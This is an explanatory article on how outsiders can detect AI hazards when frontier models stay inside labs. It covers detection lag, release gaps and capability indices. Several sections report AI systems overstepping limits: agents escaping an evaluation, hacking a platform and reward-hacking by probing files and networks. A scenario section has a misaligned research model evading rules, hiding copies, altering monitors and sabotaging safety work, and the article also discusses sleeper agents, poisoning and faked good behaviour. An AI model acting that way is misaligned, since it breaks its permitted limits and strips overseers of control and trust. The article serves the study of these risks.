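# Detecting AI hazards from outside when the most capable models are used only inside the labs

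## What does outside horizon scanning rely on, and what is lost when a model stays inside the lab?

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of hazards that are not yet established or widely recognised. Governments and health research bodies practise it across many subjects. In artificial intelligence, these hazards include models that can break into computer systems, give expert help with a biological weapon, or act against their operators' instructions. An outside scanner is anyone who looks for such signs but does not work at the company that built the model, such as a regulator, researcher, journalist or civil society group.

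Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They use a new model inside the company first, for weeks or months according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), and they may never release some models. Most of the evidence that outside scanners rely on does not exist while a model is used only internally.

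### Who scans, and from what material

Horizon scanners read a great deal of seemingly unimportant material to find weak signals, which the UK Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* describes as items that look like background noise until someone connects them with other information. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that these signals tend to appear in the very large number of documents outside academic journals. Scanning therefore needs a steady supply of such documents, which depends on people having a reason to write them.

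Government foresight teams, such as Policy Horizons Canada and Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, study any subject a government might have to plan for, including AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models directly. Its findings inform day-to-day dealings with AI companies and national security partners, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Independent evaluators such as METR do similar testing. METR also studies what the companies publish. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve developers, including how often each promises to test its models. Academics and journalists do much of the remaining outside scanning.

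Probably the most systematic effort is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process in which a news service gathers over 150,000 articles and language models sort the stories about AI into incidents (events in which an AI system led to harm), hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and everything else. The stories are only one to four days old at that point. Both definitions cover the development of an AI system as well as its use, so a dangerous episode inside a laboratory would count, but the monitor cannot include an episode that no journalist has heard of. Its 2026 entry *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* exists because the press had the story. The same limit applies to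 *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, which sorts the monitor's material into 14 themes and so reflects media coverage as much as harm.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) look for signs of scheming, an AI system's covert pursuit of misaligned goals, in transcripts that users have posted online. Their approach doesn't depend on journalists, but it works only if people outside the company have used the model.

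### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six steps, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. Four stages matter to an outside scanner: training, internal use, limited access and general release. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced cyberattack abilities, had reached limited access by April 2026, and its dates are public.

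During training, the developer feeds a model enormous amounts of text and other data, typically for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and then refines it with examples and rewards. Outsiders may know that a company is training a model, but they have nothing to test, and even the developer may not yet know what the model can do.

Staff at Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Outsiders know the February date only because Anthropic later included it in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The start of internal use can also be hard to date. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, during late-stage training, and that more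 staff began using it over time.

Limited access began on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it to a small set of cybersecurity partners. At this stage the public can read a document but mostly has no way to check it. Evaluators sometimes get access at this stage too. Delaney and colleagues report that METR had OpenAI's GPT-5 for three weeks before its public launch. The fourth stage is general release. In April Anthropic had no plan to release Mythos Preview generally, on the grounds that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers with little human help.

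| Stage | What the developer may publish | What outsiders can gather for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A general safety policy; executives' remarks about models to come | Leaks |
| Internal use | Usually nothing about the particular model until later | Leaks and staff gossip |
| Limited access | An announcement, a system card, findings from testers it has chosen | Accounts from partners, if they are free to talk |
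| General release | A system card and product documentation | Independent tests, user reports, posted transcripts, cases of misuse, news stories, entries in incident databases, rivals' analysis |

The right-hand column lists the public signals, meaning evidence that anyone can observe without the developer's permission. Nearly all of them are in the bottom row. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) goes further, claiming that internal use generates no such signals and that outsiders learn only what a company chooses to disclose. That seems slightly too strong. Participants in the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mentioned insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting about capabilities. But outsiders get this kind of information by luck, and it can come late. An Anthropic employee once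 told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, but the remark was published in 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous.

System cards describe tests from before release, but outsiders don't see them until the model comes out. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were already products when outsiders learned from their system cards that staff had apparently been using them internally.

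### What internal deployment is, and how the internal model differs from the product

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the evaluator Apollo Research, define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively by the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper add a boundary on the other side: the system must already be performing tasks, which separates internal deployment from a tool still under construction. The arrangement may last a few weeks or the model's whole life. (Legislators have their own definitions of deployment, which do not always match.)

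*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider definition, which covers any model that a lab uses for work that shapes its own research or infrastructure, including models that customers can also buy. This has some merit, because a company can run a public model in-house with the filters off. An outsider who has tested the public version will know roughly how capable it is but not what the company lets it access. The narrower definition still works better for studying lost signals, because it picks out the models that outsiders have never used.

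The internal version can differ considerably from the eventual product even when both share the same underlying model. Before release, developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and put content filters around it. Inside the company, researchers also use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. When Stix and colleagues described these differences in April 2025, they called parts of their account speculative because outsiders had so little information. The Mythos Preview system card has since disclosed that Anthropic kept helpful-only snapshots during training and used one in a trial of how much the model helps people with virology.

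Internal models can also have access that no customer's model has. An external chatbot cannot run code on the developer's servers, but according to Kwon and Casper, an internal research system may read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Stix and colleagues raise the possibility that such a system could be allowed to alter its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or the mechanisms used to oversee it, though they had no public evidence that any company allows this.

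Finally, much of the work is AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's code. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

Releasing a model therefore restores less outside visibility than one might hope. Anyone can test the product once it is on sale, but those tests reveal much less about how the same model behaves when its refusals are removed and it is given access to the company's code and put in charge of a training run.

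### Warning time

How much the delay matters depends on when the harm comes. A simple timing model helps here. It is this reference's own device and does not come from the literature:

**warning time = date of harm − date outsiders learn of the hazard**

The date of harm is when harm would occur if nobody outside responded. A positive result is the time available to act, and a negative one means that the harm came first.

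Suppose a developer's new model is very good at breaking into the software that hospitals use to schedule patients. Staff start using it on 1 March, the company releases it on 1 June, and a university group testing the public version discovers the ability on 15 June. Suppose also that the danger comes from customers. A criminal gang buys access, spends the summer working out a method, and is ready to attack its first hospital on 1 September. The warning time is 78 days, during which hospitals can patch their software and a regulator can press the company to restrict the model.

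In another version of this example, the developer's dates are the same but the harm comes from a different source. On 10 April an internal agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, breaks into a real hospital's system during what its operators thought was a contained exercise. The university group works as quickly as before and makes its discovery on 15 June, so the warning time is minus 66 days.

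It helps to split the dates into intervals. Let *h* be the time from the start of internal use to the harm, *g* the time from the start of internal use to release, and *d* the time outsiders need after release to notice the hazard. Then

warning time = *h* − (*g* + *d*)

In the example, *g* is 92 days and *d* is 14. The value of *h* is 184 days for the customers' attack and 40 days for the internal accident. The detection lag is the time between a hazardous capability or event arising and outsiders learning of it. If the model had the ability from the first day of internal use, the lag is the sum in brackets, 106 days, in both versions of the story.

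Better scanning of released models can shorten only *d*. If the university group had found the ability on release day, the internal accident would still have happened 52 days earlier. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) likewise argues that a safety test run after internal use begins but before release does nothing to prevent misuse during that internal use.

In practice, *g* varies. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Mythos Preview was available internally 42 days before it was announced, and an outsider who relied on the announcement would have had no warning of anything that went wrong in between. If a company never releases a model, *g* has no end, and outsiders may learn of a hazard only from the harm it does, which makes their warning time zero at best. Such cases may become more common. Of the 20 interviewees in *AI Researchers'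 Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* who clearly addressed the matter, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. These are predictions from a small group, and other participants pointed to the commercial pressure to sell.

A positive warning time is not always enough. If the hospitals need four months to replace their scheduling software, 78 days is too short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who risk ineffective or harmful measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Short warning times all but rule out waiting. Some warnings, though, are useful even to people who can do nothing about the model. METR gives the example of image generators. If people know that a company can produce photorealistic pictures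 of any scene, they can be suitably distrustful of pictures.

### Capability, use and incident

The timing model's main simplification is that it treats "learning of the hazard" as a single event. An outsider may not know that a capability exists, how the company is using it, or that something has gone wrong.

Capability, use and incidents call for different evidence. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers show capability by disclosing scores on standard tests and describing where internal models outperform public ones. To show use, developers would report which tasks the models do, how long the models run without a human steering them, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Evidence of an incident comes from logs, a staff member's report or damage to somebody else's computers. Incidents here include failures that hurt nobody, which the OECD would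 classify as hazards.

An outsider who knows one of the three may still not know the others. Suppose someone at the invented developer had leaked a test score on 20 March showing how well the model breaks into hospital software. Warning time for the April accident would have become positive, at 21 days, but the leak would have revealed only the model's capability. Hospitals would have prepared for criminals, who did not yet have the model, and nobody would have thought to ask whether the developer's own agents could reach the internet. Conversely, a hospital that finds an intruder in its system on 10 April knows about an incident but may not know that an AI model was responsible, let alone an unreleased one.

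A model's capabilities and uses can become known before it causes any harm. An incident comes too late to warn of the damage it has already done, but it may be a good warning of something worse if outsiders hear about it and can interpret it. Kwon and Casper doubt that outsiders could interpret it. Regulators who receive only reports of failures can't compare them with normal operation, so they would struggle to tell a one-off failure from a recurring one.

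## Which hazards can arise before release, and what outside trace would each leave?

The hospital example assumed that an internal agent could break into someone else's computers 40 days after staff began using it. How realistic that is depends on the hazard, because some harms cannot begin until a model has customers, but others require only a copy of the model on a server.

### Harm without a release

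Companies in most industries test products before selling them because the main danger is to the buyer. Carmakers crash-test cars, and toy companies check for choking hazards. In January 2025, METR argued that AI fits this pattern only if the harm comes mostly from malicious customers or mass adoption. It described three other ways a model could endanger the public before release.

One hazard is that somebody steals the model's weights, or the technical secrets needed to build a similar model, and uses them to do damage. Another is internal misuse, where an employee uses the model to cause harm for ideological or practical reasons. The last is misaligned agents, which pursue goals that nobody gave them. They might sabotage research, copy their own weights out of the company or persuade people to help them. METR thinks this could begin during training, before any employee has used the model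 for work.

If a company stops using a model, it ends internal misuse of the model and misbehavior by its agents, but the risk of theft remains for as long as the weights exist.

Of these arguments, the one about misaligned agents has the clearest support from events in 2026. In July, OpenAI models got out of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a single internal-only model. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that it had never intended to release that model. A rule requiring safety tests before release would therefore not have covered it. OpenAI also deactivated the model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access, which makes sense if the weights themselves are a hazard.

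METR's first recommendation was to test models for dangerous capabilities earlier. OpenAI's models escaped during such a test, so although early testing still seems right, it needs strong containment.

The July agents did not keep control of anything for long. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, a set of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against efforts to shut it down. It expected that the robustness agents could plausibly achieve would increase substantially within months.

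The evidence on theft is more mixed. A handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). This was unauthorised use, which is less serious than theft of the weights, and it happened during limited access rather than purely internal use. But it shows that the wrong people can get into a restricted model within hours. There seems to be no comparable public case of misuse by a developer's own staff, though this is weak reassurance because a careful employee would leave little for outsiders to find.

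### A misaligned model that does AI research

Stix and colleagues follow one of these possibilities much further. A model is misaligned when its goals differ from what its developers intended, perhaps because they rewarded the wrong behaviour by mistake, or because good behaviour in training did not carry over to real work. Their first scenario puts such a model in charge of AI research automation, the use of AI models to do the work of building better ones. It goes roughly like this:

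1. The company gives a capable model the broad job of improving AI research. The model does well and cuts the cost of training to a third.
2. Its impressed managers hand it harder projects, more computing power and more freedom.
3. The model runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its instructions. It concludes that it needs more resources, that getting around the rules is justified and that it should protect its goal from interference.
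4. Whenever a workaround succeeds, training rewards it, so the habit grows stronger. In the extreme case, the pursuit of power replaces the original goal.
5. The model entrenches itself. It might hide copies of itself, take control of data centres, alter the monitoring software or sabotage safety research that could expose it.
6. When somebody finally notices, copies are working throughout the company and its partners, and the developers may be unable to regain control.

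The third step relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer interruptions. A model could therefore come to seek power even if nobody built it to. I expect most disagreement to be about the fourth step, because a company that spots the workarounds can penalise them and stop the sequence there.

 

OpenAI's own investigation gives that step some support. It found that a training run behind the July model had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing network settings. But those agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they had a patient plan to take over the company.

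An outsider would see very little of this. The only outward sign of the first two steps is faster progress, which looks like success. The next three steps take place on the company's own machines.

Stix and colleagues also worry about how fast AI could progress, even if the model works as intended. They start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that training a model to the same performance takes a third of the computing power. They then suppose that AI systems doing research raise that factor to nine. The company would then make a year's progress at the old pace in six months, since 9^0.5 = 3.

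Raising the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 9 would double the pace of progress, because gains multiply. This has been described as a tripling, but that would take a factor of 27, or a year's progress every four months. Even at double the pace, a developer could make what used to be six months of progress in three months of internal use, so an outside scanner could infer less from the public model about what the company has.

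### Power that builds up unseen

In the primer's other scenario, the models may do exactly what their users ask. The company automates its research and improves its models almost entirely through better software, so it does not need the large purchases of chips and new data centres that outsiders have used to follow AI progress. Stix and colleagues conclude that such an "intelligence explosion", a rapid loop of AI improving AI, might produce no warning visible to outsiders.

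The company then has a workforce that it can copy at will and that works around the clock. It can outcompete human-run firms in almost any industry it enters, and regulators move too slowly to respond. The primer describes two paths from there. In the first, governments may come to depend on the company's systems for critical work, giving it political power without anyone planning it. In the second, an executive and a few trusted researchers use their unrestricted access to the newest model for their own ends. They could run persuasion campaigns, break into automated military systems and, at the extreme, attempt a coup without the many people a traditional coup needs, any of whom might refuse or talk.

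The scenario is more speculative than loss of control, and its secrecy probably would not last. Even if a company hid its better code, it could not easily hide that it was winning in one new industry after another. Charnock and colleagues point to an earlier sign, a shift of computing power and staff towards internal work, which would indicate how fast a company is automating its research. Outsiders would need the company to disclose those figures. Otherwise, customers might notice tighter usage limits, but these have many innocent explanations.

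### Theft and sabotage

Acharya and Delaney put theft first in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), while the Apollo primer leaves it out of its scope. A frontier training run costs close to $1 billion and needs chips that American export controls try to keep from rivals such as China, so a ready-made model is attractive to steal. A rival that waits for the public release will always be some months behind, so it must steal the internal model to reach the frontier. An internal model that can do AI research is worth even more.

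*The Hidden AI Frontier* also gives reasons to doubt that companies could stop a determined state. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for AI developers, from level 1, which deters hobbyists, to level 5, which should withstand the world's most elite attackers. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level 2. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

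In later work, Delaney and colleagues are less concerned about outside hackers, arguing that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and may be harder. The two positions are compatible, since an internal model can be more valuable to steal without being less well guarded. But a stolen internal model would be harder to recognise, because nobody outside the developer has seen its output and could compare it with that of a suspicious new system.

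Keeping a model internal makes it much harder to copy by distillation, because a rival must collect the model's answers to train another model on them. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that the NSA, CISA and FBI have accused China-based AI companies of distilling American frontier models.

Saboteurs would get in the same way as thieves but would tamper with the model instead of copying it. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney expect them to do this during development and testing, when staff are changing the model frequently. They cite a 2023 experiment in which as few as 100 poisoned training examples could manipulate a model's output. In 2024 other researchers built "sleeper agents", models that pass safety tests and misbehave only under a specific condition. A corrupted model that helps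 to train its successors can corrupt them too. A misaligned model might do this without any saboteur, which Acharya and Delaney call "successor sabotage".

This kind of sabotage weakens the assumption that release exposes hidden problems. Outside testers could examine a sleeper agent for months and find nothing, because they don't know what triggers it.

### Means, motive and opportunity

In their guide, Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, trace most of these hazards to either AI models that misbehave on their own initiative or insiders (employees or contractors) who abuse their access. Either can lead to sabotage of the company's AI research, catastrophic misuse such as a large cyberattack, or an unauthorised copy of the weights leaving the company.

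Each of these hazards requires a model or person with the means to do the harm and conceal it, a motive, and an opportunity. A model that can copy its own weights and has access to them still won't do so without a motive. Delaney and colleagues expect that, as models improve, developers will first lose the ability to argue that a model is safe because it lacks the means. Arguments that a model lacks the opportunity depend on access controls and monitoring, which can break in unforeseen ways. Delaney and colleagues think that safety will eventually depend mostly on models having no motive to cause harm, which is hard to measure because models sometimes fake good behaviour.

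An outsider can get a rough idea of an internal model's means, at least as a lower bound, from the same developer's public models. Tests on those models may hint at motive, but neither the models nor the tests reveal much about opportunity.

The guide leaves out harm from simple incompetence, such as a model writing bad code for a task beyond its abilities. It also fits the power scenario poorly, because an insider threat is usually someone acting against the company, but in that scenario the people abusing the model may be running the company.

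### Who would notice first

| Hazard | What an outsider could observe | How early | Who probably notices first |
|---|---|---|---|
| An internal agent attacks outside systems | Intrusions and stolen credentials | During the attack or within days; the source may take longer to identify | The victim |
| A rogue deployment on the developer's own machines | Nothing, unless the agents reach the outside world | Possibly never | An employee, or nobody |
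| Sabotage of AI research or successor models | Odd behaviour in a later public model | After that model's release, if at all | An employee, or nobody |
| Theft of weights | A rival's unexplained jump in capability; intercepted messages | Weeks to years after the theft | An employee or an intelligence agency |
| Unauthorised use of a restricted model | Online gossip; tips to journalists | Two weeks in the Mythos case | Somebody who knows the users |
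| Misuse by staff | A hacked system; attempts to buy dangerous materials | Usually at the time of the harm | A colleague, otherwise the victim |
| Runaway AI research | Leaks; sudden improvement in products | Late, unless staff talk | An employee, then perhaps a rival |
| Power concentrated in one company | Rapid success in new industries; unusual political influence | Once the company uses its advantage | An employee outside the inner circle, a rival or nobody |

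Only the rows on outside attacks and unauthorised use are based on public cases from 2026. The other rows are inferences from how each hazard would work, and the timings are rough.

Even a victim may not know where an attack came from. According to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been hit by an autonomous cyberattack, and OpenAI revealed days later that its models were responsible.

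Those who notice a hazard may also not tell the public. An intelligence agency may keep a theft secret to protect its sources, and a rival that hears of a breakthrough may prefer to copy it quietly. Most rows of the table list employees, often as the only people likely to notice the hazard before it does damage.

### Is internal use the safer stage?

*AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* argues that AI development is more like research on pathogens, which can escape from the laboratory, than like a carmaker driving a faulty prototype around its own campus, where it cannot hit a pedestrian in town. The carmaker example illustrates the sensible case that a model is safest before release, when it has few users and the company has vetted them and can monitor what they do.

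Keeping a model inside the lab does protect against mass misuse by the public. The criminal gang in the hospital example could not use the model until it could buy access, and METR agrees that testing before release can prevent many harms of this kind. Acharya and Delaney call the delay before release an "adaptation buffer", during which security firms could use the new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers have anything as good. Theft would end this protection early, and a thief could train away the model's safety measures.

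The small number of users is less reassuring when they include AI agents. A few hundred researchers may each be running many agents, and the risk of a rogue deployment depends on how those agents behave.

Vetting has limits even for people. One member of the group that got into Mythos Preview worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which said the company's security standard could not defend against sophisticated insiders. A background check on an employee also reveals nothing about the model. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), a memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argues that a misaligned model with privileged access in a government agency can pose the same risk as a disloyal member of staff, so agencies should monitor it as they would a person.

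Monitoring is the strongest part of the case, because a company can log its own systems far more thoroughly than it can monitor its customers' use, but it may not do so. Stix and colleagues note that companies have weaker commercial reasons to invest in safeguards for internal models, and safeguards can make a model less useful. In July, OpenAI was deliberately running its models with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to learn what the models could do. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent getting forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp the significance. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, three days after the victim had gone public. OpenAI has since promised to use much more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning, which might catch the next case sooner.

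None of this helps against concentrated power, because the people at the top of a company choose whom to vet and who reads the logs. Limiting who can use the model also leaves fewer people who could object or tell anyone outside.

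## How far ahead of public models are internal ones, and can outsiders work it out?

The release gap is the difference between a developer's best internal model and its best public one, in time or in measured capability. If outsiders knew its size, they could test the public model and estimate roughly how capable the internal one was. They don't know it for most frontier developers, but Anthropic is the exception. In a chart of its internal and public models, the gap averages about five points on an index of general capability over seven months of 2026, which is roughly two months of progress at the company's recent pace.

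### A gap of five points

A chart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the scores of Anthropic's public models alongside those of internal snapshots. METR saw internal test scores for the report but had to accept Anthropic's redactions. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* compares the two sets of scores day by day, from late February, when an early version of Mythos Preview reached staff, to late September, the date of an internal model known to outsiders only as "Model 4". The average difference was about 5 points. Under other assumptions, it ranges from 4.5 to 5.4, with the higher figure accounting for a period when Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5 was off the market.

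This estimate is one person's calculation from a published chart, made in support of a policy proposal, but the method is simple and anyone can repeat it. The estimate may be a little low, because METR dated each internal snapshot by when most Anthropic employees could use it, and a smaller team may have had the model earlier. The gap also varies a lot around the average, jumping whenever staff get a better model and shrinking whenever the public does.

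No equivalent chart exists for OpenAI, Google or Meta. OpenAI's July incident involved a model the company never meant to release, so the gap between its internal and public models may follow quite a different pattern from Anthropic's.

### What a point measures

The index is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which the research group Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it relies on item response theory, a statistical method best known from educational testing, where it makes it possible to compare pupils who sat different exams. Each model has an ability score *θ*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *b* and a steepness *a*, which determines how sharply results improve as models get better. In its standard form, the theory predicts:

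share of tasks correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known results. It can do this even if no model has taken every test, which is useful because most have taken only some.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1 (both invented). A model with a score of 150 gets half the tasks right, and a model with 155 gets 62%. Two much stronger models, at 180 and 185, get 95% and 97%. The difference in ability is still five points, but the gap on the benchmark has shrunk from 12 percentage points to 2, and a few badly worded questions could hide it. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated.

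A point therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of tasks, but comparing two models gives a sense of scale. On Anthropic's chart from April, Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, scored roughly 153. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back, scored roughly 161, so five points is more than half the gap between them.

### From points to months

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes the trends needed to convert points into time. The company fitted two straight lines to its models' scores, with a break at Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. Scores rose by about 15.5 points a year before the break and about 28.8 a year after it. So five points is worth:

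- 5 ÷ 15.5 × 12 = 3.9 months at the old pace
- 5 ÷ 28.8 × 12 = 2.1 months at the new pace

The same arithmetic run backwards shows what a fixed delay does when progress speeds up.

| Delay before release | Gap at 15.5 points a year | Gap at 28.8 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 points | 2.4 points |
| 3 months | 3.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 6 months | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |

If a company always released its models after three months, the gap between its internal and public models would still grow from about 4 points to about 7. An outsider who measured the gap only in months would miss this growth.

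These sums combine figures from different documents, which is only valid if each document uses the same index. Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's public one. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and few results link it to the public data, so *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* warns against comparing the two directly. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, outside parties estimated that Mythos Preview was on trend on the public index, which combines 37 benchmarks. On Anthropic's index it was 5.8 points above the trend. Subtracting a public model's Epoch score from an internal model's Anthropic score would therefore partly measure the difference between the indexes.

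Brinton's 5 points and the two trends all come from Anthropic's version, but the 5 points and the trends are about seven months apart, and the scale may have shifted as the company added models and tests. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, published nine days after the Mythos announcement, gives the old trend as 13.6 points a year instead of 15.5. At that rate, five points would equal 4.4 months. The conversion is good enough for a rough estimate, but too imprecise to support claims about differences of a few weeks.

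### How fast Anthropic is moving

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That is close to the ratio of the two April trends, 1.86, which gives some support to the later trend.

METR's estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1 to 2.9 times the old trend of 15.5 points a year, the five-point gap represents between six weeks and three and a half months of progress.

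When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Epoch believes that a faster trend had already begun in early 2024, so the comparison period was not a slow one.

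All of this concerns well-specified tasks with a clear right answer. A model can improve quickly on those and more slowly on others, such as running a long, messy project.

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current speed-up. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. If that is right, the models that outsiders can't test are helping to determine how fast the release gap grows.

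### Mythos Preview, from staff to public

Averages can make the gap look smoother than it is. Mythos Preview shows how it developed for one generation of models.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since staff had it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic staff get an early version of Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives access to selected partners | 42 |
| 16 April | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model, to the public | 51 |
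| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws its two most advanced models on government orders | 108 |
| 1 July | Claude Fable 5 returns, with extra safeguards | 127 |

Anthropic knew about the model's most worrying ability for part of the first 42 days. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that by March the company had stumbled on hacking ability at the level of a nation state. In April it announced Project Glasswing, an attempt to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. Insiders therefore knew between one and six weeks before the public about an ability that affected everyone who runs a computer network.

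The wider release is harder to date because the public got a different product. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) treats Fable as the public counterpart of Mythos. If that is right, ordinary customers had something comparable by 12 June at the latest. They then lost it for 19 days after the US Commerce Department used export controls to force its withdrawal, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Government action can therefore widen a release gap suddenly, even when what the company can do and wants to sell hasn't changed.

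Even the July release didn't fully close the gap. Crosman (2026), in *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger*, reports that the restored model routes requests that trigger its security controls to another model, Opus 4.8. That makes sense as a way to protect the public, but it means a university group testing how well Fable 5 can break into a hospital's software may get some of its answers from Opus 4.8.

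*Model access for third parties* lists safeguards like these as a source of unequal access, separate from late release and no release at all, and expects non-release to be the most severe. Safeguards may matter more for hazard detection than that ranking suggests, because they most restrict the abilities that a scanner most wants to test. An index that averages hundreds of benchmarks would barely reflect this restriction.

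### Extrapolating from public models

Without a chart like METR's, outsiders can start from the public models and work forwards:

internal score ≈ latest public score + pace × delay

Outsiders have to guess both the pace of progress and the delay before public release. Suppose a company's new public model scores 170. An outsider who assumes the old pace and a three-month delay will put the best internal model at about 174. If the company has moved to the faster pace, the right answer is 177. If the delay has also grown to six months, the right answer is 184, and the outsider's estimate is about 10 points too low, which is more than the difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

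Something like this nearly happened in April. Opus 4.7 scored about one point above Anthropic's old trend, which is within the normal scatter, so that model alone gave outsiders no sign of anything unusual at the company. Its staff had already had an early version of Mythos Preview for seven weeks, and by Anthropic's own figures the finished model was four to five points better. Outsiders knew this only because Anthropic chose to announce a model it was not going to sell.

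The public record was still useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and then continued at the usual rate. The internal models rule that out, but including them raised the estimated speed-up only from about 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. A careful reader of system cards would have been nearly right about the size of the speed-up but might have been wrong about whether it would last. Because Anthropic wrote those cards itself, this supports disclosure more than independent extrapolation.

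Some well-informed people made worse forecasts. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

The data available for extrapolation is also getting worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's quarterly review of public models, finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Saturation is probably one reason. When every model scores near the maximum on a test, the results can't show much about which is ahead, as in the example of the models at 180 and 185. According to METR, Anthropic's internal benchmarks are increasingly saturated too, so better access would not solve this problem.

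### Why acceleration makes it harder

If progress has been steady at 15.5 points a year for two years, an outsider who is missing the last three months of data loses very little, because they can extend the trend. Those months matter much more when the rate of progress has just changed, because the earlier data won't show the change.

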